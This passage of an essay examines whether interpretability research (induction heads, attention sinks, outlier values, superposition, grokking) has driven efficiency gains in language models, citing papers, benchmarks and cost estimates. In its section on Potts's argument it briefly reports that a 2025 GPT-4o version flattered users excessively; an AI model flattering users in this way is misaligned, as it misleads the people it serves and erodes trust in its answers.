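Allen-Zhu trained each model at two learning rates chosen from a wider search, and in every setting the worse Canon run beat the better plain run on the 13-benchmark average. The plain baseline was also strong. At 8 billion parameters, it scored 2.5 points higher than a transformer Nvidia trained on the same data with the same number of tokens.

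However, the recipe also changes how the model encodes position. Standard transformers of this type rotate each token's queries and keys according to its position, while the Canon models rotate only a quarter of each head's dimensions. The results in the table therefore reflect both changes.

Mixing tokens also made each training step about 13% slower in the first implementation, so a 30% saving in tokens saves only about 20% of training time. Allen-Zhu later combined the Canon operations with neighbouring ones and measured a slowdown of 2.1–3.3%, though on a different model and newer hardware.

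Faster induction can explain very little of this saving. At 8 billion parameters, 28% of the training text is about 280 billion tokens, whereas the models that Olsson and colleagues studied had formed induction heads after about 5 billion. The plain transformers could also retrieve information from a text. They answered correctly at least 99.5% of the time when Allen-Zhu scattered five people's birth years through 500 tokens of unrelated text and asked for one of them.

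With 4,000 tokens of unrelated text in the prompt, the Canon recipe raised the smallest model's accuracy from 39.8% to 93.1%. But those prompts could exceed the model's training length of 4,096 tokens, and Allen-Zhu thinks the reduced rotation probably helps beyond that length. A better explanation for the general gain is that attention no longer has to pass information between neighbouring tokens, at any stage of training or in any layer.

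The gains on long chains of links have not carried over either. Allen-Zhu gave the models three birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, then asked for a birth year that required combining two statements. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did clearly better than the 33% expected from guessing. They scored about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text.

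### Convolutions found by automated search

Automated architecture search has also led to this kind of change. It produced the model in *Primer* (2021), by David So and colleagues, which appeared a few months before Anthropic first described induction heads. On the task used for the search, the model matched a transformer's quality with less than half the compute.

To see which of the search's modifications reliably helped, So and colleagues then removed them one at a time. One of the two best was a short convolution on the queries, keys and values. The other squared the output of the MLP's nonlinear function, which does not involve neighbouring tokens, so the convolution accounts for only part of the saving. Allen-Zhu learned of *Primer* only after releasing the first version of the Canon paper. In a direct comparison on the artificial tasks, convolutions at all four points worked better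 than a *Primer*-style convolution inside attention alone.

Other researchers had combined convolutions with attention for speech and images by 2021. The idea could therefore have come from their work, or from a guess that nearby words matter, without any analysis of circuits.

In 2019, Olah asked whether deliberate design could compete with architecture search. In this case, architecture search found the convolution first. Engineers couldn't learn from the search why the convolution helped, but they didn't need to know if they only wanted a better model.

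### Credit for the idea and evidence of a gain

KV shifting passes the credit and design tests more clearly than almost any other claimed capabilities insight. Its designers started from the induction circuit, found the step that forces the circuit to use two layers, and removed it. The large-scale gain is less well established, because the training data are private and it isn't clear how carefully Baichuan tuned the baseline.

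The reverse is true of Canon layers. The gain is large for such a small change, it holds up against a tuned baseline, and the saving shows no sign of shrinking up to 8 billion parameters, but the work doesn't directly credit interpretability. The missing citation doesn't rule out an influence, because by 2025 the two-step account of recall was familiar enough that a researcher could use it without having read Anthropic's papers. Still, the case for counting Canon layers as a product of interpretability rests on a resemblance.

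Induction heads also had a more indirect influence through H3, whose designers included a shift operation partly because of them. Allen-Zhu traces the short convolutions in Mamba and several later models to this operation. On the 2025 paper's artificial tasks, the convolution in Mamba-2 contributed more than the state-space mechanism, and without it Mamba-2 performed only as well as a much simpler linear-attention model. If this result holds more widely, interpretability deserves more credit for the Mamba models than the history of Mamba's selection mechanism suggests.

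Canon layers took little from H3 beyond fast, ready-made code. Even with fixed random weights, the convolution gave large gains on the artificial tasks, so its details can't matter very much.

The best evidence at scale comes from two very large open models. According to Allen-Zhu, Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model from Thinking Machines Lab, applies short convolutions to its keys and values, and Marin 535B-A23B applies them to its keys. Both also apply convolutions to the outputs of their attention and MLP blocks. Marin's key convolution is close to smeared keys with a longer reach. Both models came out after the Canon code, so Canon layers are a more likely source than the 2022 experiment, but the timing doesn't show what influenced their developers. It is also unclear whether Baichuan has used KV shifting in its commercial models.

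The case that work on induction heads made a counterfactual contribution is weak. *Primer* already had the convolution, and Allen-Zhu reached a more effective version without knowing about *Primer* or citing the work on induction heads. Smeared keys, which take a one-line formula, had been public since March 2022, yet Xu and colleagues still described the field as nearly empty in late 2024. If developers had lacked only the induction finding, they would probably have adopted the change sooner. They seem to have lacked a demonstration that the change still helps after a trillion tokens, and at roughly $100,000 for each 8-billion-parameter run, few people outside the large companies could have provided one.

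## Attention sinks, outlier values and cheaper long-context models

Short convolutions are meant to make attention work better, but memory is often the more pressing problem for companies that serve models with long prompts. A transformer stores the keys and values it rereads for each new token in a *KV cache*, which grows with the text.

The cache can take up more memory than the model. Take a model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers in each key or value, and suppose that each number takes 2 bytes. Every token then adds

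2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB,

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. A prompt of 131,072 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, takes 16 GiB. If the model has 8 billion parameters, its weights take about 15 GiB at the same precision. Many users can share one copy of the weights, but each of their documents needs its own cache.

Developers can shrink the key-value cache by keeping fewer tokens, keeping all tokens for only some attention heads, or storing each number in fewer bits. Researchers who studied the internals of trained models have contributed to all three methods, though many of these researchers had little connection with Anthropic's research on circuits.

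### Why attention heads favour the first token

The simplest way to shrink the cache is to keep only the last thousand or so tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that this breaks many models as soon as the first token leaves the cache. They gave Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, a 65,000-token book and measured its perplexity with equally sized caches that kept different tokens.

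| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The last 1,024 | 5,158 |
| The first 4 and the last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| The same, with line breaks in place of the first 4 | 5.60 |

The line breaks worked almost as well as the original words, so the model needed tokens in the first positions, but which tokens they were hardly mattered. When Xiao and colleagues plotted the attention patterns of a smaller Llama-2 model, they saw that heads in all but the first two layers attended heavily to the first token. They called such tokens *attention sinks*.

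They traced the cause to *softmax*, the function that turns a head's scores *s* into weights *w*:

*w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

A head's attention weights always sum to one, even when the head has nothing useful to read. For example, a head that links pronouns to names has nothing to link at a token that isn't a pronoun. Suppose the first token scores 10 there and 1,000 others score 0. Since exp(10) is about 22,000, the first token gets 96% of the attention. If its value is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream, as it should. But if the software deletes the first token, the other 1,000 share all the attention instead of 4%, and the head writes about 23 times as much of their content into the stream.

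The first token makes a good sink because every later token can attend to it. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training a small model in which the first ten tokens could all attend to one another, and the sink moved to the fifth token.

Xiao and colleagues used the finding to build StreamingLLM, which keeps the first four tokens and a window of recent ones. In the example model, a cache of 2,048 tokens takes 256 MiB, however long the text. With this method, Llama-2 models with up to 70 billion parameters and several other model families processed 4 million tokens without breaking down. Some models needed the method less than others. Deleting the first tokens raised Falcon-7B's perplexity only from 12.1 to 17.9.

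StreamingLLM was up to 22 times as fast as the best alternative at the time, which recomputed the whole window for every new token. That speedup is useful for a chatbot that runs all day, but the model still can't use anything that has left the window. For example, a user might mention a nut allergy in the morning and ask for a recipe in the afternoon. If the first message has left the window, the model may write a fluent recipe that contains almonds.

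### Models trained without a sink

Developers can also remove the need for a sink before training. Evan Miller had suggested in a 2023 blog post that softmax should have an extra 1 in its denominator:

*w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ))

The 1 in the denominator acts as an extra token whose score and value are always zero. The pronoun head can now give all 1,000 tokens a score of −10, and their combined weight falls to about 4% without a sink. In ordinary softmax, lowering every score by the same amount does not change the weights.

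In models with 130 million parameters, Kaul and colleagues found that this change cut the first token's share of attention from 46% to 4%. The models didn't get better at predicting text, which suggests that a sink does little harm in ordinary use. Xiao and colleagues tried the same formula in a model of similar size, but it still broke down without its first tokens. They preferred to put a learned token at the start of every training text. A model trained this way needed only that token as its sink, instead of the two that the ordinary model needed. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released with open weights in 2025, use a version of Miller's idea in which each head learns its own term for the denominator.

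Alibaba's Qwen team used a different method to build a model without attention sinks. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by a *gate*, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. When a head has nothing to add, the gate can shrink its output to almost zero, whichever tokens it attends to. The team compared more than 30 variants, mostly in models with 15 billion parameters (about 2.5 billion active per token) trained on 400 billion tokens.

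| Variant | Perplexity | MMLU | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.03 | 58.8 | 46.7% |
| Gate on each head's output | 5.76 | 60.8 | 4.8% |
| The same gate, kept between 0.5 and 1 | 5.90 | 60.1 | 45.1% |
| Gate on the values | 5.82 | 59.2 | 29.7% |

The gate on the output slows the model by less than 2%. Its extra parameters don't explain the gain, because perplexity fell only to 5.95 when Qiu and colleagues used the same number of parameters to add attention heads instead.

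The disappearance of the sink doesn't explain most of the gain either. The gate on the values gave more than three-quarters of the improvement in perplexity while the first token still received 30% of the attention, and the restricted gate gave nearly half of it with the sink almost intact. Qiu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the gate making attention more expressive. It sits between two linear steps, one that computes the values and one that writes out the result. Without a gate between them, the two steps together can do no more than a single, limited linear step.

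The gain also shrank in the longest runs. After 3.5 trillion tokens, a gated model with 1.7 billion parameters had a perplexity of 6.13, compared with 6.18 for an ungated model of the same size, and scored half a point higher on MMLU. But gated models trained more stably and tolerated learning rates at which the ungated model failed, so a developer could gain more from gating than this comparison shows.

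Sinks seem to matter more when developers stretch a model to longer texts than it trained on. Qiu and colleagues took models that could handle 32,000 tokens and rescaled their position encodings to reach 128,000 without further training. Before the rescaling, the gated and ungated models scored within 0.3 points of each other at 32,000 tokens on RULER, a set of long-text tasks. After the rescaling, the gated model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens and the ungated one 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models relying on sinks can't adjust when their position encodings change, but they offer no rigorous explanation.

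Their account of the research suggests that the sink played little part in the design. They set out to learn what gates do in attention, noticed that the best gates were usually close to zero, and only then guessed that sinks would disappear. Gates were already familiar from recurrent networks, and in *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), Yelysei Bondarenko and colleagues had added one to attention to help heads do nothing. Bondarenko's team wanted to remove extreme values inside the model, which are a separate obstacle to a smaller cache.

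### Retrieval heads and selective caches

StreamingLLM treats all attention heads alike, so it deletes the same earlier text for every head. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) offered a reason to treat them differently. It identified particular heads that retrieve facts from long texts, and explained that some methods of compressing the context, including StreamingLLM, lose those facts because these heads can no longer reach the words they would copy.

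Researchers find these heads with a "needle in a haystack" test. They insert a short statement, the needle, at a random place in a long, unrelated text and ask the model a question that the statement answers. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes how they then score each head. A head gets credit for a token if the model is writing that token and the head's largest attention weight falls on the same token in the text. The head's score is the share of the needle it copies in this way, averaged over many tests. If the needle is "The ferry leaves from pier nine at noon" and a head's largest attention weight falls on six of the eight words as the model repeats them, the head scores 0.75 on that test.

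Like induction heads, retrieval heads find an earlier position and copy from it. The 2024 paper presents their discovery as an advance in mechanistic interpretability because it ties a specific part of the network to a specific algorithm. The paper also reports that models descended from the same base model use the same retrieval heads, even after further training on long texts or chat. A company could therefore locate the heads once and reuse the list for every model it builds from that base.

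The paper urged researchers working on cache compression to take these heads into account, and *DuoAttention* (2024) builds on the distinction between retrieval heads and the rest. Retrieval heads keep the full cache, while the others, called streaming heads, keep only the sinks and a window of recent tokens. If a quarter of the key-value heads in the example model are retrieval heads and the rest keep 1,024 tokens each, the cache for the novel-length prompt falls from 16 GiB to about 4.1 GiB. If half of the heads are retrieval heads, it falls to about 8.1 GiB.

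Modern architectures limit the saving because several query heads usually share one key-value head, which already saves memory. In a layer with 32 query heads in 8 groups of 4, two retrieval heads in different groups are only 6% of the heads, but they require keeping a quarter of the layer's cache.

The arithmetic leaves out the accuracy lost with such a cache, which depends on whether the list of heads is complete. The needle test finds heads that copy a phrase word for word. Counting the times a character changes her mind may depend on heads that never copy anything, and a cache designed using only the needle test could delete information those heads need.

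The discovery of retrieval heads is the finding about the cache most closely connected to the study of circuits. The researchers who found these heads placed their work in that field, and the compressed cache treats heads differently because of their finding. *From Interpretability to Performance* tries to optimise the retrieval heads themselves, to make models better at long texts as well as cheaper to run.

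### Why outlier values get in the way of low precision

Storing the cache in 4 bits per number instead of 16 would cut it from 16 GiB to about 4 GiB without deleting anything. The same conversion, called *quantization*, also shrinks the weights and speeds up the arithmetic. A simple version divides each number by a step size, rounds the result to a whole number from −7 to 7, and multiplies by the step size when the number is needed again.

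The step has to be large enough to cover the biggest number in the group. If all the numbers lie between −1 and 1, the step is 1/7, and 0.60 comes back as 0.57. If one of them is instead 20, the step grows to about 2.9 (20/7), and all the others come back as zero because they are smaller than half a step, or about 1.4.

Large language models do contain such outliers. Tim Dettmers, a researcher who works on efficient models, reported that a few coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. These outliers were a nuisance for engineers, and *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explained why they also contradicted the three Anthropic researchers' theory of the transformer. Every part of the model reads the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another, so one could rotate the whole stream, undo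 the rotation in the matrices and get the same outputs. No coordinate should therefore be special, and a large feature should be spread thinly over all of them.

They measured the problem in a model with 200 million parameters. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280. They also used a more general measure, *kurtosis*, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few values are extreme. It should be close to 3 if no coordinate is special, but it was far higher in the model.

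Elhage and colleagues then tested the possible causes one at a time:

1. Normalisation rescales each coordinate by its own learned factor. When they replaced these factors with a single one for the whole stream, the model performed the same and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.
2. Computers round numbers, which could make some coordinates more convenient than others. But rotating a trained model's weights at random barely affected its performance.
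3. They trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of the stream fell to almost exactly 3. When every layer shared the same rotation, the outliers reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers did their computing.

The remaining possible cause was Adam, the standard method for updating weights in training. Adam scales each weight's update using a running record of that weight's gradients, so it treats the coordinates in which the weights are stored differently from other directions. Elhage and colleagues thought Adam was probably responsible but did not claim to have proved it.

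Later experiments support them. A LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, cites their note as its main motivation. It reports that small models trained with plain gradient descent, which has no such scaling, showed no sign of special coordinates. Kaul and colleagues found the same in a larger model. Its kurtosis was 140 when trained with Adam and about 3 with plain gradient descent, though it learned far more slowly with plain gradient descent.

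### What efficiency research took from Anthropic's note

Several groups trying to make models cheaper used the 2023 note, although it was about a puzzle in transformer theory and proposed no way to do so.

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) cites the note for an earlier form of its kurtosis measure, the finding that changing the type of normalisation doesn't help, and the effect of random rotations. The researchers replaced Adam with SOAP, a method that rotates the weights' coordinates before it scales the updates. In a standard model with 125 million parameters, converting the weights and activations to 8 bits raised perplexity from 15.4 to 59.0 after training with Adam, but only from 14.8 to 16.4 after training with SOAP. With SOAP and no normalisation layers, the increase was 0.16.

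Kaul and colleagues built a similar method, OrthoAdam, which applies a fixed random rotation to the gradients. They combined it with Miller's softmax because neither change was enough alone. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, converting the weights to 4 bits raised perplexity from 13.3 to 13.6, while the same conversion raised the ordinary model's perplexity from 13.4 to 3,578. The gap is this large partly because they used a very basic conversion, which companies would not use on an ordinary model. Kaul and colleagues mention the Anthropic note only briefly, as earlier work that ruled out rounding as the cause of the outlier values.

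Sinks seem to cause some of the most extreme outlier values but few of the others. In their smallest model, Miller's softmax cut the kurtosis at the first token by two-thirds but left it unchanged at the other tokens, so their other conclusion, that sinks and outliers are unrelated, is slightly too strong.

Park, Lee and colleagues make the most direct use of the note in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (2025). They credit Elhage and colleagues with the idea of privileged bases and designed their method to remove them. The method trains most of the weights with the Muon optimiser instead of Adam, adds a matrix that spreads out any outliers in the token vectors, and gives each normalisation layer a single scale. Elhage and colleagues had tried the same normalisation, apart from a constant factor, in 2023, but it did not help on its own because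 Adam was still producing outliers.

Park and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, and their method added 2% to the training time. With 4-bit numbers, the model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. Their shorter runs, on 100 billion tokens, show which parts of the method mattered. The results in the last column also use a rotation inside the MLP blocks to spread out any remaining outliers.

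| Training method | Full precision | 4-bit | 4-bit with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 41.5 | 26.8 | 26.9 |
| Muon alone | 41.5 | 29.0 | 38.4 |
| Muon and the other changes | 41.4 | 37.5 | 38.9 |

Without the rotation, the full method is far better than Muon alone. With the rotation, the benchmark difference is half a point, although the full method leads more clearly in perplexity (13.5 against 15.8). Other researchers had developed Muon to speed up training, so a developer who adopted it for speed and added a rotation would get most of the benefit without thinking about privileged bases.

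A separate line of work, which deals with outliers after training, also relies on rotation. A rotation that spreads an outlier of 20 evenly over 1,280 coordinates reduces it to about 0.56 in each. *QuaRot* (2024) builds such rotations into a finished model's weights without changing its outputs, then converts the weights, activations and cache to 4 bits. It reports that the 4-bit model keeps 99% of the original accuracy on tasks without examples in the prompt.

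Elhage and colleagues had rotated a transformer in the same way a year earlier and found that its kurtosis fell to 3. They were testing a theory, but adding a rounding step would have turned their procedure into a compression method. The people who later developed that method seem to have drawn on other work. *DFRot* (2024), a later refinement, traces it to a compression technique called QuIP, and *QuaRot* credits a paper by its own lead author for the idea that a model can be rotated without changing its outputs. Even with the best rotations, converting weights, activations and cache to 4 bits together is still unreliable, according to *OffQ* (2026).

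### Potts's argument and the case against it

Christopher Potts credits the study of attention with fundamental improvements, and gives attention sinks and outlier values as his two examples. He is answering sceptics who see little sign that interpretability contributed to the great recent advances in data, architectures, fine-tuning and efficient inference. He argues that all major innovations come from extensive analysis, however informal, of how networks learn and behave.

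StreamingLLM fits his description well. Its designers looked at attention patterns, formed a hypothesis, tested it by replacing words with line breaks, and designed a cache based on the result. The idea that an attention head attends to an unimportant token when it has nothing to contribute also comes partly from academic interpretability. Kaul and colleagues credit it in part to a 2019 study of the language model BERT by Kevin Clark and colleagues, presented at a workshop on analysing and interpreting neural networks.

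This history is arguably weak evidence about the circuits programme at Anthropic and elsewhere. Clark and colleagues published before that programme turned to language models. Neither discovering sinks nor developing the gate required tracing a circuit, and engineers who wanted cheaper inference did most of the work. If Anthropic had published nothing, StreamingLLM and gated attention would probably look much the same.

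This reply is right about sinks but doesn't cover everything in Potts's example. Park and colleagues took a concept from an Anthropic note, and the retrieval-head paper describes its work as part of mechanistic interpretability. Potts's own claim, however, is too broad. If any informal look at a network's behaviour counts as interpretability, almost every engineer does it, and the claim that all major innovations depend on interpretability becomes true more or less by definition. It then doesn't help anyone decide which research to fund or which papers to withhold.

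The five tests distinguish these cases better than the label does. StreamingLLM passes on design, and on scale with models of up to 70 billion parameters, but it helps only in long sessions where the model doesn't need the earlier text it drops. The gain from gated attention is well measured against strong baselines, but the case is weak on design because the gate came before the explanation. Retrieval heads do well on credit and design. Their gain is harder to judge because it depends on the task and on how many heads keep the full text.

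The work on outlier values explicitly credits interpretability research and shows a large gain at 4 bits, but the largest model that Park and colleagues trained has only 1.4 billion parameters. Rotation methods, by contrast, work on existing models of any size and don't require a company to change how it trains.

All of these findings could probably have been reached another way. Bondarenko, Miller, and Xiao and colleagues all described idle attention within the same year, and researchers found similar behaviour in image models at about the same time. An engineer could have found StreamingLLM's remedy without looking inside a model, because performance collapses as soon as the first token leaves the cache, and keeping that token is an obvious thing to try. Outliers were known to hinder quantization before Anthropic's note, so someone would eventually have tested other optimisers. The note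 probably led to that test sooner, because it had ruled out two plausible causes and left the optimiser as the main candidate. Retrieval heads would have been the hardest to find by trial and error, because a model with hundreds of heads has too many combinations to test them all.

Anthropic's note is also a difficult case for anyone deciding what to publish. It described no new capability, and the only result that looked practical was that a model works equally well when rotated. A reviewer in March 2023 would have had little reason to connect that result with more efficient inference, but within about a year *QuaRot* had used the same rotation to run models in 4 bits.

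Potts wants interpretability researchers to look for methods that lead clearly from analysis to better models. He is less satisfied with the field's record on safety, where he thinks it is not yet close to its goal. His example is the 2025 version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. As far as the public knows, OpenAI found the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it with further training and a new system prompt, without analysing circuits or internal features. If he is right on both counts, interpretability has so far done more for performance than for safety, as people worried about dual use feared.

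## Superposition, grokking and the study of training

The cases so far mostly concern how models use attention and memory, but interpretability researchers also study how networks learn and how they store what they learn. A developer who understood this well might get the same ability from fewer parameters or less training. The tenfold saving in compute that Hobbhahn and Chan imagined would come from this kind of understanding.

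### How a small network stores extra features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built networks small enough to understand completely that still stored more features than they had dimensions. The input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, one for each feature. Each feature is zero with probability *S*, its *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into *m* dimensions, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then tries to recover it:

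- *h* = **W***x*
- *x′* = ReLU(**W**ᵀ*h* + *b*) = ReLU(**W**ᵀ**W***x* + *b*)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *b* is a learned constant for each feature. Column *W*ᵢ of the matrix is the direction in which the network stores feature *i*. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance *I*ᵢ that the researchers assign to each feature.

Without the ReLU, the network stores the *m* most important features at right angles and ignores the rest. Its loss behaves like the sum of two terms:

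Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(1 − |*W*ᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*ⱼ(*W*ⱼ · *W*ᵢ)²

The first term falls as the network stores more features. The second, *interference*, rises when the features' directions overlap. In a linear network, an extra feature is never worth the interference it adds. A ReLU changes this because when one feature is active, any feature pointing away from it receives a negative signal, which the ReLU sets to zero. A negative *b* can remove small positive signals too.

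Elhage and colleagues trained such a network on five features of varying importance, with two dimensions to hold them. When all the features were always active, it stored only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

Five features arranged as a regular pentagon show why sparsity matters. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by 0.31, while the others are 144° apart and overlap by −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, and *b* is −0.31, the output for feature 1 is 0.69, which slightly longer vectors would bring back to 1, and the output for every other feature is zero. But if features 1 and 3 are both active, each gets 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, so their outputs are zero. Feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive,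 gets 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31, so the network wrongly outputs it in place of the two active features. Two or more features are active together 26% of the time at 80% sparsity, but only 8% of the time at 90%, when the denser packing becomes worthwhile.

Large networks have far more room for superposition, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues proposed that real networks roughly simulate much larger ones in which few neurons are active at once, but they said it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

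The toy model doesn't give developers a method for building better models. If the proposal is right, ordinary training produces superposition by itself, so the theory explains an efficiency that models already had.

### From overlapping features to scaling laws

Three physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took the toy model closer to practice. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used a close variant to explain why larger language models predict text better, and why the improvement follows such a regular curve. Their argument has four steps:

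1. A model stores far more features than its width *m*, the number of dimensions in its residual stream, so the features' directions overlap.
2. Two random directions in *m* dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*.
3. Interference adds to the model's error roughly in proportion to the squared overlap.
4. Doubling the width therefore halves this part of the error.

The second step follows from geometry. If we rotate the space so that one direction lies along the first axis, the overlap is the first coordinate of the other direction. The squares of that direction's *m* coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/*m*. A typical overlap is therefore about 1/√*m*, or 0.03 at a width of 1,000 and half that at a width of 4,000.

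Earlier theories of scaling had mostly assumed little superposition. With little superposition, the error comes from features the model leaves out, and it follows a smooth power law only if the features' frequencies do. Liu and colleagues varied the amount of superposition by changing *weight decay*, a standard setting that shrinks the weights a little at each training step. Negative weight decay, which pushed each feature's vector towards length 1, produced strong superposition. The error then fell as about 1/*m* for a wide range of feature frequencies, and toy models of equal width did better with more superposition.

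They tested the theory on four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and measured the overlaps in the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores. The squared overlaps fell roughly as 1/*m*. After they subtracted a part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size, the remaining loss fell as 1/*m* to the power 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results on Chinchilla, a family of models that Google DeepMind trained to study scaling, they inferred a similar power of 0.88 ± 0.06.

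The overlap result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a matrix of random numbers would give the same 1/*m*. The loss result is more informative, but the wider models in these families are also deeper. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss must come from the processing in the layers, which their theory doesn't cover. They also cite an earlier theory that predicts the same 1/*m* for a different reason, though they think it applies mainly to models with more parameters than necessary.

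The theory could be commercially valuable if it is right. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grows roughly as the width *m* to the power 2.5, so doubling the width takes almost six times as many parameters. Liu and colleagues suggest that training methods that encourage superposition could let a small model match a larger one. Their example is nGPT, a transformer that keeps its internal vectors and the rows of its weight matrices at length 1. Its designers reported that it trains faster. However, nGPT predates the theory, which only offers a reason why it might work. Testing the suggestion would require two language models that differ only in how much they use superposition, and Liu and colleagues trained only toy models.

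### The cost of making models readable

Their advice is the opposite of what most interpretability researchers want, because superposition makes neurons hard to understand. Several groups have tried to train models with less of it. If superposition makes networks efficient, these models should perform worse for their size, which is the trade-off Casper described.

Anthropic's SoLU models of 2022 seemed to avoid most of this loss in performance. SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by a softmax taken over the whole layer, so the most active neurons suppress the rest. This change alone made models worse, but Anthropic's researchers recovered nearly all the loss by adding a normalisation step. They suspected that this step also let the model restore features that SoLU had suppressed. The small remaining loss may therefore partly reflect superposition that persisted in a less visible form.

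In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced how many they kept, to about one weight in a thousand in their sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections, so the model was less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

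The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues removed as much of the model as they could without making it fail the task. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, *dense* model with the same loss. One circuit, with 12 parts and 9 connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP block flags the opening quote and records whether it is single or double. A later attention head finds the flag and copies the quote type to the end of the string.

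Gao and colleagues estimate that their interpretable sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. If that ratio held for an 8-billion-parameter training run like Allen-Zhu's, which cost roughly $100,000, an equally able sparse model would cost between $10 million and $100 million. Some of the extra compute is due to the current training method, which leaves many neurons permanently inactive, and to hardware that handles dense matrices best. Gao and colleagues think both could be improved, but that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones or reach frontier capability.

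The trade-off between capability and interpretability can be improved. When Gao and colleagues made a model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights, it became both more capable and easier to interpret. However, they struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Other researchers now study these models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of the remaining weights are individually meaningful, far more than in dense models, but describes the models as retaining only "some language modeling capability".

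The sparse models revealed a fault in ordinary ones. One circuit tracks how deeply a Python list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists caused this error in the sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. A developer might use such a finding to repair a model, though these models are tiny and larger ones may have a better method of counting brackets.

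### Grokking and attempts to speed it up

Research on how networks acquire a skill might also help developers make them acquire it sooner. In grokking, a striking example of slow learning, a network generalises suddenly long after memorising its training data. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in small transformers that learned arithmetic tables.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what one such network had learned. Its task was addition modulo 113, in which the count returns to zero after 112. A clock face does the same with 12 numbers. Nine o'clock is at 270° and five o'clock is at 150°, and the two angles add up to 420°, one full turn plus 60°, which is two o'clock. The network placed each number at an angle θ on a circle and used sines and cosines to add the angles. It scored each possible answer *c* to the sum of *a* and *b* by

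cos(θ(*a*) + θ(*b*) − θ(*c*)),

which is highest when *c* is correct. Neighbouring answers are only about 3° apart and get nearly the same score, so the network combined several circles on which the numbers stand in different orders.

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, they could measure its strength throughout training. It grew steadily long before the network improved on new problems. The sudden jump in performance came when the network discarded the answers it had memorised. Weight decay was essential because it favours a compact general rule over a large table of memorised answers.

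Such a long delay looks wasteful, and several groups have tried to shorten it. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, treated the *gradients*, the signals that tell training how to change each weight, as a series over time. They guessed that the fast changes from one step to the next lead to memorisation and that the slow drift leads to the general rule. They therefore amplified the drift:

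- *μ*ₜ = α*μ*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)*g*ₜ
- *ĝ*ₜ = *g*ₜ + λ*μ*ₜ

Here *g* is the ordinary gradient, *μ* is its running average, and training uses *ĝ* in place of *g*. The setting α controls how long past gradients influence the average, and λ controls how much weight the average gets in *ĝ*.

The main test of Grokfast was multiplication modulo 97, on a transformer with 423,000 parameters. Ordinary training took 39,890 steps to reach 95% accuracy on new problems. An early version of Grokfast, which averaged the last 100 gradients, took 2,940 steps, and adding weight decay cut the number to about one-fiftieth of that for ordinary training. Each step took 2.4 times as long, so training was about 20 times as fast overall. The running average described above needs much less memory than this early version. Using the slow drift alone didn't work at all.

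Lee and colleagues also sped up grokking in small networks that classify handwritten digits and film reviews or predict the properties of molecules. These networks don't normally grok, but earlier researchers had found ways to make them do so, such as starting the film-review network with unusually large weights. On the digits, Grokfast cut the delay by a factor of 22 and raised the final accuracy from 89.8% to 91.2%, which is still lower than a simple network reaches with normal training. This suggests that Grokfast mostly removes a handicap that the experiment had introduced.

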